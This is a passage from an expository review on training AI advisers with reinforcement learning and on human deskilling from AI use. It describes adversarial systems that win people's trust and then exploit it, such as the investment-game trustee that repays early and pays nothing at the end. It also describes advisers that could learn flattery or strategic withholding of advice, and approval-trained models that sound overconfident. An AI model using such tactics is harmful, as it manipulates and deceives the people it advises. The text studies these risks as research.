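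The *state* describes the situation before each decision. Here it included which of four concepts the question tested: exercise intensity, the person's goal, safety or a medical condition. It also included four yes-or-no facts:

- whether the participant had a high *need for cognition*, a personality trait that makes people inclined to think hard even when they don't have to
- whether they had done well on three opening questions without help
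- whether they had done well so far on questions about the same concept
- whether the AI's recommendation was correct

Four concepts and four yes-or-no facts make 4 × 2⁴ = 64 states.

The system's four possible *actions* were to show nothing, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

The *reward* was

*r* = (1 − *λ*)*p* + *λd*,

where *p* is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly, and *d* is 1 if they correctly answer a later test question on the same concept without AI help. The researchers set *λ* to 0 to train for accuracy now, to 1 to train for learning, and to 0.5 for a mixture.

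The *discount factor*, *γ*, sets how much future rewards count relative to the current one. At 0 they don't count, and close to 1 they count almost as much.

For training data, 142 people answered 24 questions each while the displays varied at random. The researchers used *offline* reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record, because letting a system experiment on live users can be risky. Their algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the value of showing display *a* in state *s*. For each recorded decision, it moves that estimate towards

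*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*),

which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best display in the next state, *s′*. The finished policy picks the display with the highest estimate in each state.

The accuracy policy had both *λ* and *γ* at 0, so each estimate is roughly the share of past participants who answered correctly after seeing that display in that state. This is the contextual bandit described earlier, learning from recorded data instead of live trial and error.

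Estimating the effect of four displays in each of 64 states requires 256 estimates, and the record held 3,408 decisions, or about 13 per estimate. For states in which the AI was wrong, there were only about seven decisions per estimate. An average of seven answers can easily be 20 points off, so the policy's choice in any single state means little, though patterns that recur across many states are more trustworthy.

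### What the accuracy policy learned

When the AI was right, the accuracy policy mostly showed its recommendation with an explanation, and sometimes the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, the policy usually showed nothing to people with a high need for cognition. For people with a low need for cognition, it either showed nothing or offered the button.

The button seemed a strange choice because it let people see wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues went back to the training data and found that people with a low need for cognition had pressed it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Offering them advice was therefore almost the same as withholding it. The researchers had expected the button to make people curious and more engaged, but the algorithm favoured it simply because it had worked.

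This policy takes advantage of people's habits but mostly doesn't exploit them in the sense used here, because its gains don't depend on people being unaware of the rule. Explaining the rule would probably increase the gains. People who knew that recommendations appeared only when the AI was right would follow them more readily, and if they knew that the button tended to hide wrong advice, they would have even less reason to trust what it revealed.

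### How well the policies worked

The researchers tested the policies on new participants in two experiments. In both, people answered questions without help before and after the advised questions, so the researchers could measure learning.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 316 | 964 |
| AI accuracy | 71.4% | 73.3% |
| Comparison displays | Recommendation and explanation every time | The same, explanations only, or random displays |
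| Did the accuracy policy beat them on accuracy? | Yes, for both groups | Yes, for both groups |
| Group reported to have beaten the AI | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
| Did the learning policy teach more than the accuracy policy? | Only for low need for cognition | No |

In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition were right 59% of the time alone and 75% with the accuracy policy. The AI alone was right 71.4% of the time, so this was complementarity, but the team's lead over the AI was small. The researchers found the lead statistically significant (*p* = 0.006), but the standard error they give for the team's accuracy, 3 points, is almost as large as the lead. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition reached 77%, about 4 points above the AI.

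The improvement over always showing advice is better supported than the lead over the AI, because it appeared in both groups and both experiments.

The gains in learning were weak and inconsistent. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from the learning policy than from the accuracy policy, but no more than from seeing a recommendation and explanation every time. In the second experiment, none of the three trained policies taught either group significantly more than the others. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second experiment left less room for learning because it had 15 advised questions instead of 21. The available displays also limited what any reward could achieve, since the explanations gave facts about exercise but didn't show how to weigh one need against another.

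In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more when they always saw explanations alone than when they always saw recommendations too. But they also overrelied on the AI, making more mistakes when it was wrong. The explanations were factually correct even then, so someone could learn a true fact about running and still wrongly choose it for a person who needed yoga.

### The system knew when the AI was wrong

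The policy's main rule was to show advice when the AI was right and withhold it when the AI was wrong. This rule depended on one of the yes-or-no facts in the 64-state description, which was whether the AI was correct. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that including this fact "is not realistic" and say that it reduced other influences on their results. A deployed system would have only an estimate of correctness, such as the AI's confidence.

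Comparing the team with an AI that was right 71.4% of the time understates how much information the whole system had. Each question had two possible answers, so knowing whether the AI was wrong was enough to determine the right one. The system could have been right every time by recommending the other set of exercises whenever the AI was wrong.

A rough calculation shows how much accuracy could be lost if the system estimates imperfectly whether the AI is right. Suppose that people follow every recommendation they see and are right 59% of the time without one. If the system always shows the advice, they are right 71.4% of the time. If it shows the advice only when the AI is right, they are right 88% of the time. If its estimate of whether the AI is right is correct 75% of the time, their accuracy falls to 77%, which removes about two-thirds of the gain over always showing the advice. Real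 participants reached 75% even when the system had perfect information about whether the AI was right, so they must have rejected some correct recommendations or done worse than usual on the questions that the AI got wrong.

The experiments show that a simple algorithm can use about 140 people's decisions to learn a useful way to present advice, but not how accurate a team would be if the system had to estimate when to trust the AI. Noti and Chen's policy, which had to make such an estimate, was right about three-quarters of the time when deciding whether to show advice.

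### When future rewards count

The discount factor determines whether training gives a system credit for changing how people behave later. Over a series of decisions, the algorithm tries to maximise the expected value of

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

At *γ* = 0, only *r*₁, the reward for the current decision, counts. The system can still gain from a bias that affects the current answer, for instance by using large red type to make people switch. It may also change how much people trust it, but training doesn't reward it for that. When *γ* is above 0, a display that makes people more receptive next time can be worth showing even if it lowers accuracy now.

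A made-up example with two decisions shows the difference. On each decision, a person has chosen one of two answers and the AI prefers the other. The AI has a 60% chance of being right on the first decision and a 90% chance on the second. The system can show or withhold its advice on the first decision, but it always shows its advice on the second. If it shows its advice on the first, the person switches half the time. The person dislikes being contradicted, so after seeing that advice they switch on the second decision only 40% of the time. If the system withholds its first advice, the person assumes it agreed with them and switches on the second decision 80% of the time.

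| Choice on the first decision | Accuracy on the first | Accuracy on the second | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the advice | 50% | 42% | 0.50 + 0.42*γ* |
| Withhold the advice | 40% | 74% | 0.40 + 0.74*γ* |

At *γ* = 0, the system shows its advice on the first decision, because the person is right 50% of the time with it and 40% without it. Once *γ* is above about 0.31, the system withholds that advice, leaving the person with an answer that is probably wrong, so that its advice on the second decision is more persuasive. Average accuracy over the two decisions rises from 46% to 57%.

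The person's extra trust rests on a misunderstanding. If they learned that the system had kept quiet to stay in their favour, they might be less willing to switch on the second decision, and in that case the gain would count as exploiting them. Anyone who examined only the second decision would miss the exploitation, because there the system gave good advice and the person followed it.

A high discount factor can equally reward honesty. A system might tell the person that it is often wrong on some kind of case, which makes it less persuasive today but helps them judge its later advice. Which of the two strategies the system learns depends on the displays it can choose from and on how people react to them.

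To learn to build trust for later use, a system also needs some record of the person's past reactions and a reward that trust can raise. Buçinca and colleagues set *γ* to 0.99 for the learning policy, but their 64 states did not record how much a participant trusted the AI. Q-learning would therefore have given the next state the same value whether the last display had left the person trusting or suspicious, unless the difference showed up in something the state did record, such as the person's recent accuracy. The reward was also for answers participants gave without AI help, which trust in the AI can't directly improve.

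### Winning trust and then using it

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict people's choices from what had happened to them so far. They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second system, which they called an adversary, to steer it. They then tried the adversary on real people. The networks that predicted choices were tiny by the standards of neural networks, with at most ten units in the layer that stored a person's history.

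In one experiment, people played ten rounds of an investment game. Each round, the player received 20 units of money and chose how much to invest with a trustee. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the trustee decided how much to pay back. The adversary played the trustee and aimed to earn as much as possible over all ten rounds.

In any single round, the trustee earns the most by paying back nothing, so a system that valued only the current round (a discount factor of 0) would never repay. The trained adversary repaid generously in the early rounds. When someone invested very little, it sometimes returned 75% of the tripled sum to encourage them. It then cut its repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

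This is the two-step example with real people and ten rounds. The adversary gave up money early because the players' trust would earn it more later. Players who knew its plan would presumably have stopped investing before it stopped repaying them.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version of the trustee to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. It too made high repayments early to build trust, but it kept repaying. In games with 155 people, it left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the random trustee did. The two versions were trained by the same method with different rewards. Li and Yin similarly changed the goal when they altered explanations first to help people and then to make their decisions less fair.

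*Decoding trust* (2023) simulated two Q-learning players, which developed high levels of trust and trustworthiness when they valued both past experience and future returns. Each player could learn from how the other treated it, whereas the people in the investment game had only ten rounds to learn, against an opponent trained on a model of people like them.

Another experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues shows how specific such learning can be. People repeatedly chose between two squares, and the adversary tried to make them prefer one of them. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, so it couldn't simply give the target more. It rewarded the target early, until people kept choosing it, and then assigned the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to pick it and notice them. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time.

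An adversary trained on simulated Q-learners raised choices of the target to only 58% when the researchers tested it against their model of human players. The adversary trained on the human model did about as badly against the Q-learners, at 55%, so it had evidently learned something about how people choose and not just a trick that works on any learner.

Timing alone can also cause mistakes. In a third task, participants pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one. An adversary that controlled only when the rare symbols appeared raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials. *Position* (2025) argues that tests of AI-assisted decision-making should account for such human factors and introduces a new attack based on timing.

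None of these adversaries gave advice or was trained to make people's answers more accurate. Their results show what reinforcement learning can do with a model of human choice, but a team-accuracy reward would lead to the same tactics only if those tactics produced more correct answers.

### Steering a partner towards better play

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) had a cooperative goal and used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players cook and deliver soup. The researchers changed the scoring so that people's usual way of playing no longer worked well. In one kitchen, for example, a soup was worth double if the human partner delivered it.

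The system learned from recorded games between pairs of people. In one test, it learned to leave a plate on the counter near its partner, who then put down an onion and plated the soup. Nobody in the recorded games had passed a plate this way. But some players had picked up a plate by mistake and left it on a counter, and others had picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. The algorithm joined the two behaviors because the first ended in the same state in which the second began.

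An adviser could learn a manipulative tactic in the same way. Some records might show that people trust a system more after it agrees with them, and others that trusting people accept doubtful advice. As long as the state included trust, training could combine these two patterns even if no system in the records had ever flattered anyone to persuade them. Checking the training data for examples of manipulation would therefore not be enough to rule out a manipulative adviser.

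In a further test, soups made only with tomatoes were worth double. The system learned to block its partner when they headed for the onions, and to return to its own work once they headed for the tomatoes. It estimated the partner's current strategy from their recent moves. Teams with this system scored higher than teams whose systems ignored the partner's strategy.

Hong and colleagues tried to show in two ways that the system had changed its partners' behaviour. First, they found that teams scored more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weak evidence, because every game starts with no soup cooking. Second, they paired the systems with a scripted partner that always fetched onions and couldn't be influenced. All the systems then did about equally well, so the system's advantage with real people probably came from influencing them. However, only ten people took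 part, and each played many games.

Blocking someone's path doesn't show them why tomatoes are better, but it probably doesn't exploit them. A partner who wanted a high score and learned about the bonus would go for the tomatoes sooner. The system blocked the path because it could only move and handle objects. If it could have sent a message, it might have earned the same reward by explaining the bonus.

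### People who start from a false belief

More recent work has tried to help people whose mistakes come from false beliefs. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated people who forget things but act sensibly on what they remember. In their task, a person must look at an object in a room, walk down a corridor and turn towards the matching object at the end. At each step, a memory of the object disappears with probability *θ*. When *θ* is 0.4, the person looks at the object several times to be safe. At 0.7, they sometimes go back to check, and at 1 they guess without looking.

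The assistant could see the maze and the person's moves, but not what they remembered. It estimated *θ* from the moves, and its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps. It could do nothing, remind the person of something they had seen, or tell them which way to go. Reminders carried a small penalty, and directions carried a larger one. The assistant's reward was the person's success minus these penalties.

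The reinforcement learning system learned to leave people with good memories alone, give more reminders to moderately forgetful people, and tell the most forgetful people where to go. Zhu and colleagues explain that severely forgetful people would quickly forget a reminder. Those with no memory at all never go to look at the object, so there is also nothing to remind them of.

In this model, an instruction changes where the person goes without changing what they believe. The most forgetful people reach the right place without knowing why it is right. Because the reward is for getting there, informing and steering earn equal credit, as described earlier. That seems harmless here, since a person who knew about their poor memory would probably still want the instruction.

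The researchers had to assume how people would respond to the assistant. Their simulated people always believe reminders and follow an instruction only when they are unsure enough of their own choice. Training can find the best way to help people who behave like this, but it can't show whether real people do. By contrast, because their data came from real participants, Buçinca and colleagues could learn that some people rarely press the button.

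*BASIS* (2026) uses simulated people who are harder to correct. Its instructions for the simulator describe someone who is sure but wrong about the cause of a problem, treats whatever happens as confirmation, and assumes they didn't try hard enough when their solution fails. An assistant that just does what such a person asks will help them pursue the wrong solution, and they may well be pleased with its help.

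### Training on approval instead of accuracy

Developers often train language models partly on people's approval. Raters compare or score responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. As described earlier, this can teach a model to sound more certain than it should.

The two rewards encourage a system to use different biases. With a team-accuracy reward and a discount factor of 0, using a bias increases the reward only when it moves someone towards the right answer, whereas an approval reward increases whenever the bias makes people like the response. If a radiologist is wrongly convinced that a scan is clear, agreeing with them gets no accuracy reward but may get a good rating. A far-sighted accuracy reward can also favour agreement, as in the two-step example, but unlike an approval reward, it does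 so only if enough correct decisions follow to outweigh the mistake.

The exercise experiments by Buçinca and colleagues show how training an AI adviser on people's approval could go wrong. In the second experiment, people with a high need for cognition felt that they had learned more from the accuracy policy than from the learning policy, but their test scores didn't differ significantly. A system trained on those ratings would have favoured the accuracy policy for no measurable gain in learning. In the first experiment, people who trusted the AI more also tended to overrely on it more, so rewarding trust could encourage overreliance. That link was only marginal among people with a high need for cognition.

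Team accuracy is a safer reward in this respect, but measuring it requires an answer key. Developers can check a diagnosis against a biopsy, while many questions people ask a chatbot have no agreed answer. Even with a key, if the recorded outcomes are wrong or unfair, the system earns reward by steering people towards them.

### Has a deployed system done this?

None of these experiments shows a deployed system, trained for team accuracy, exploiting a human bias. The adviser by Buçinca and colleagues was trained for team accuracy, but it worked with volunteers and paid online participants, had information about when the AI was wrong, and mostly used habits that would persist even if they were disclosed. The trustee in the investment game clearly exploited people, but to increase its own earnings. Li and Yin's altered explanations come closest, because they raised accuracy with scores that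 didn't report the AI's reasoning, but they were produced using a fitted response model in an experiment, not by reinforcement learning or in a product in use.

Hong and colleagues cite recommender systems as a real case of harmful influence, with effects such as wasted time on social media and polarisation. They attribute the harm to the systems having the wrong objective, so the example is not evidence about systems rewarded for correct decisions.

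To show that a deployed adviser exploits its users, an investigator would need to know what the system was rewarded for, see which displays it chose and for whom, and test whether users still responded the same way once they knew the rule. Finding that users often follow bad advice would not be enough. Few people outside the company that runs a system could do all of this, so the lack of a proven case is weak evidence about how often exploitation happens.

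## Can higher team accuracy hide weaker human judgment?

Higher team accuracy can hide weaker human judgment, because a good AI makes up for most of the accuracy the person loses. How often people get worse is less clear. Some studies found that people performed worse on their own after using AI, while others found no change or an improvement.

Higher team accuracy can hide three problems with human judgment. People may accept an AI error that they could have caught. They may lose skill because they get less practice. They may also keep a false belief because the adviser has learned to compensate for it instead of correcting it.

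Researchers have to measure each loss differently. Missed errors show up in cases where the AI is wrong. In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, for instance, advice hardly changed overall accuracy but did harm when the AI was unsure and wrong. Lost skill shows up when people work without the AI. A false belief may not show up even then, because the person is no worse than before. To find it, researchers have to compare that person with people who had the chance to learn.

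### Why the score barely moves when skill falls

With *h* for unaided accuracy, *a* for the AI's accuracy and *s* for a switch rate that is the same whether or not the AI is right, the earlier formula can be rearranged as

team accuracy = (1 − *s*)*h* + *sa*.

When unaided accuracy falls, team accuracy therefore falls by only 1 − *s* times as much, as the "Skill falls" column below shows for an AI that is right 90% of the time.

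The score can even go up, because people who sense that they are getting worse may follow the AI more often, which is sensible if the AI is better than they are. In the last column below, *s* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 as human skill falls.

| | Before | Skill falls | Skill falls and people switch more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Switch rate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Team accuracy | 86% | 84% | 87% |
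| Share of the AI's errors that people correct | 14% | 12% | 6% |

The bottom row assumes two possible answers and independent errors. Under those assumptions, the human contributes little as a safeguard even at the start, and that contribution falls by more than half while the team's score rises by a point.

Even when team accuracy falls, the change is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 86% to 84% at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital would need about 5,000 decisions from before the drop and 5,000 from after. Detecting the underlying drop in unaided human accuracy, from 70% to 60%, would take about 350 unaided decisions from each period.

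An AI can be worth using even if higher team accuracy hides a decline in human judgment. In this example, the person was right 70% of the time before the AI arrived, and is now right 84% of the time with it and 60% without it. The hospital's average accuracy is still higher than before unless the AI is unavailable for more than 58% of decisions. That average is less reassuring if the AI tends to fail on the cases that matter most, or if its accuracy drops after the staff have lost the skill to notice.

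In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect this problem to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. The 2026 paper is a literature review and position paper with no new data.

### An adviser that works around a false belief

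An adviser can keep a person from learning by choosing information the person already knows how to use. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyse a model in which an algorithm chooses which medical tests a doctor orders. The doctor interprets the results and predicts the patient's risk. The algorithm selects tests to make the doctor's predictions as accurate as possible, using both each test's true importance and the importance the doctor assigns to it.

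Let *wᵢ* be the true weight of test *i* in predicting the risk, and let *bᵢ* be the weight the doctor gives it. If the tests are independent, their results have the same spread and the doctor is right about the average risk, the doctor's expected squared error is

(sum of *wᵢ*² over the tests left out) + (sum of (*wᵢ* − *bᵢ*)² over the tests used).

Leaving out a test loses its information, but using it adds any error the doctor makes in reading it. A test improves the prediction only if the weight the doctor gives it has the right sign and is less than twice the true weight.

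Noti and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who greatly overrates the most informative of three tests:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if left out | Error if used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, using tests 2 and 3 gives the lowest error, 0.0925. Using all three gives 0.2525, which is worse than using none (0.14). An algorithm that considers only the current patient therefore leaves out test 1, although it is the most informative test.

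The choice of tests can change if the doctor learns from using them. Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm selects all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero from then on. If it leaves out test 1, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one. After three patients, the total error is lower with all three tests.

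Whether the algorithm accepts the early mistakes depends on the weight it gives later patients. Noti and colleagues call this weight the algorithm's patience, and it works like the discount factor *γ* in reinforcement learning. In the example, the algorithm includes test 1 only if *γ* is above 0.64. If the doctor learns more slowly, so that each use corrects only a tenth of the remaining misjudgment, *γ* has to be above about 0.90.

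Noti and colleagues prove that making the algorithm more patient, or the doctor a faster learner, never leads the algorithm to choose a less informative set of tests. With enough patience, it always chooses the most informative set. It has less incentive to teach a doctor who learns slowly. Noti and colleagues also prove that the algorithm can always do as well as possible by keeping the same set of tests from the first patient onwards. It therefore doesn't need to start with easy tests and add harder ones later, and a test it leaves out at the start may never appear.

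The problem would not show up in the team's record. Over a thousand patients without test 1, the error stays at 0.09, and the doctor still gives the test a weight of 0.8 at the end. If the hospital then removed the algorithm and the doctor ordered all three tests, the error would rise to 0.25.

The algorithm gains by working around the doctor's mistaken belief, whereas an exploitative display gains by using such a belief. Neither corrects the mistake, and the model rules out the simplest remedy, telling the doctor the right weight.

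### Skill and delegation over time

The masking formula treats skill and switching as separate numbers, but each can affect the other. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces many similar tasks, does some alone and hands the rest to an AI. The person's skill, *θ*, runs from 0, the level it decays to without practice, to 1, which is perfect. The share of tasks they delegate is *p*, and the AI's skill is *θₐ*. Two equations describe how skill and delegation change:

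rate of change of *θ* = *θ*(1 − *θ*)[(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − *Δpθ*]

rate of change of *p* = *κp*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *θₐ*)²]

In the first equation, (1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) represents learning from practice. It is largest when the person does most tasks alone and still has much to learn. The term *Δpθ* represents forgetting, which grows with delegation. *Δ* sets the strength of forgetting.

The second equation compares the person's squared error, (1 − *θ*)², with the AI's. If the AI's is smaller, the person delegates more; otherwise, they delegate less. The constant *κ* sets how quickly they adjust. The factors *θ*(1 − *θ*) and *p*(1 − *p*) keep *θ* and *p* between 0 and 1.

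If a person always delegates the same share of tasks, their skill settles at the same level wherever it starts. With *Δ* at 2, someone who delegates 20% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.67, and someone who delegates half ends up at 0.33. This decline comes from ordinary lack of practice, and the person can reverse it by delegating less.

When delegation responds to results, two outcomes are stable. Either the person becomes fully skilled and stops delegating, or they delegate everything and lose their skill. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome, so two people who start almost alike can reach opposite outcomes.

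A better AI moves this boundary and enlarges the low-skill region. For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, the boundary lies at

*p* = (1 − *θₐ*)/(1 − *θₐ* + *Δθₐ*).

Suppose a person has a skill of 0.5 and delegates 20% of tasks, with *Δ* again at 2. If the AI's skill is also 0.5, the boundary is 33%. The person delegates less than that, so they get enough practice to become fully skilled. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the boundary is 11% for someone equally skilled and no higher for someone less skilled, so the same person ends up delegating everything. They would have to become more skilled than the AI to stop relying on it, but they delegate too many tasks to get the practice they need.

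Performance may improve for a while, because someone less skilled than the AI gets better results by delegating. Huang and Vishnoi prove that such a person eventually does worse than they would have without AI. In their simulations, this point can come much later when the AI is better, so delegation seems to help for longer.

The model also covers people who misjudge the AI's skill. Overestimating it enlarges the low-skill region, because people then delegate even when they would do better alone. A display that inflates the AI's confidence could have this effect if it also raises people's opinion of the AI's skill, and this is the closest the model comes to describing a system that uses a bias.

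The pessimistic long-run result depends heavily on the assumption that anyone who practises alone eventually becomes perfect. Under that assumption, working without AI must eventually give better results, however good the AI is. In a task where people's skill levels off well below the AI's, someone who delegated everything would lose their skill but still get better results than they could alone.

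The main version also assumes that people learn nothing from the tasks they delegate. In a variant where they learn from the AI's output, the low-skill outcome remains but is less severe. If this learning is as strong as forgetting, skill settles at half the AI's level. The model fits some advice systems poorly. For example, a radiologist who must record an answer before seeing the AI's still practises on every scan.

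Huang and Vishnoi say their model describes qualitative patterns, and Noti and colleagues prove results about an idealised learner whose beliefs always move towards the truth. Neither model is calibrated to predict how many months of AI use would harm a doctor's judgment.

### When colleagues stop checking

People also take cues from each other about whether to check an AI's work. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 people over 100 rounds. In each round, a person could solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or check it. Checking took effort but revealed how good the answer was. People who accepted answers unchecked got a weaker and overly optimistic signal of the AI's quality.

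Biswas scored overreliance by counting each wrong answer accepted unchecked as 1 and each partly correct answer accepted unchecked as 0.5, then averaging over all decisions. With a poor AI and hard tasks, the score was about 0.30. Letting people learn from each other's experiences made their opinions of the AI more alike but left the score about the same. When they could also see colleagues accepting answers unchecked, and this made doing the same more attractive, the score rose to about 0.51.

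On hard tasks, the simulations also show how a good AI can make people's judgment look better than it is:

| | Poor AI | Good AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52% | 84% |
| Overreliance score | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Relied on themselves when that was better | 26% | 4.5% |

With the good AI, accuracy was higher and the overreliance score was lower. But people almost never used their own judgment when it would have served them better. The overreliance score fell largely because the AI made fewer mistakes for them to accept.

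Biswas presents the simulation as a way to isolate mechanisms, so its numbers depend on the chosen settings and aren't estimates of what happens in a real workplace.

### Endoscopists working without AI

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then switched the software on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked with and without it.

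The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years in practice.

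A clinic that looked only at AI-assisted examinations could easily miss such a drop. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. They also ask whether the trials overstate this benefit, since doctors in the comparison groups may also have used AI and got worse at working without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this suggestion hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each comparison group had used AI before.

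The study can't show that the software caused the drop, because it compared patients seen before and after the software arrived without randomly assigning them. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. The drop remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences could explain some of it. Zhou points out that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. The review found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in this study.

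The more serious findings didn't change much either. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after, too few cases to show a difference.

Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something they had practised for decades. They may instead have become less watchful because they were used to the software pointing out growths. In an earlier study by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. If they kept this habit when the software was off, they could miss growths they were still able to recognise.

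A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in doctors' polyp detection after AI was removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

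| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors had a significantly higher detection rate with AI. Their raw rate was also higher after AI than before, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. Experienced doctors' rates didn't change significantly in any phase. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse after AI than before, five did better and two stayed about the same.

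These results are reassuring but don't rule out a loss. Among experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change between the first and last phases includes a drop from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. The inexperienced doctors did fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes a loss harder to detect, and their growing experience could have offset some of it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect might therefore be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the software enough to lose any skill, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

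According to Pedersen and colleagues, a study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI held steady over the three years after the software was introduced, and that doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a published letter about the study, calls this a "reassuring signal". But doctors may improve over three years even without the software, so the study can't separate its effect from that of experience.

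Together, the colonoscopy studies give stronger evidence of a temporary drop in attention than of a lasting loss of skill, but the evidence for both is weak.

### Experiments that took the AI away

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI use from the effects of time and experience. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading experiment in which 85 people worked with an AI and 83 without. Everyone then answered three final problems alone. Those who had used the AI solved 76% of them, compared with 89% for the others. They also skipped more problems than the comparison group, which skipped about 1%. Some of the gap may therefore come from lower effort, which could recover faster than a lost skill. The paper's earlier experiments, on mathematics, showed the same pattern.

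*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several other experiments. In one by Shen and Tamkin, professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and didn't finish the task significantly faster. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, which may include the reading experiment, AI improved performance at first but lowered it by about 0.42 standard deviations once people worked alone. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

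Other experiments found no harm. In a 2025 essay-writing experiment, Fan and colleagues gave some of their 117 participants access to ChatGPT. Essay scores improved significantly, but the groups didn't differ detectably in how much they learned or how well they could apply it elsewhere. People with ChatGPT monitored their own work less, and their better essays didn't show that they had learned more.

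People have also learned more with AI than without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students studied a topic with or without AI and then took a test on which AI was forbidden. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. A smaller advantage remained a week later. But students who had used AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which could have inflated their scores.

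*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* appears to describe the same experiment, by Contractor and Reyes. According to the paper, the gains were concentrated among students who asked the AI to explain concepts, and students who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the AI.

These results suggest that asking for an explanation helps learning and asking for a finished answer harms it. That is plausible, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated and might have learned more anyway. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to an AI that only explains or one that only gives answers.

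*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, comes closest to measuring the masking effect directly. Participants worked alone, then with the option of AI help, then alone again. Judging people by their results with AI would systematically overestimate how well they do without it. In the last phase, those who had requested help solved 3.42 items per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The study randomized the cost of asking for help, but participants still chose whether to ask, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

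The same problem arises outside the laboratory. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI use. Two programmers can submit equally good work there even if one learns from the AI and the other only copies from it. Yao linked the users to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The patterns were consistent with the qualification process selecting people who had used AI to supplement their practice and excluding those who had used it as a substitute. This evidence is observational, but it illustrates why a score earned with AI is a poor measure of unaided skill.

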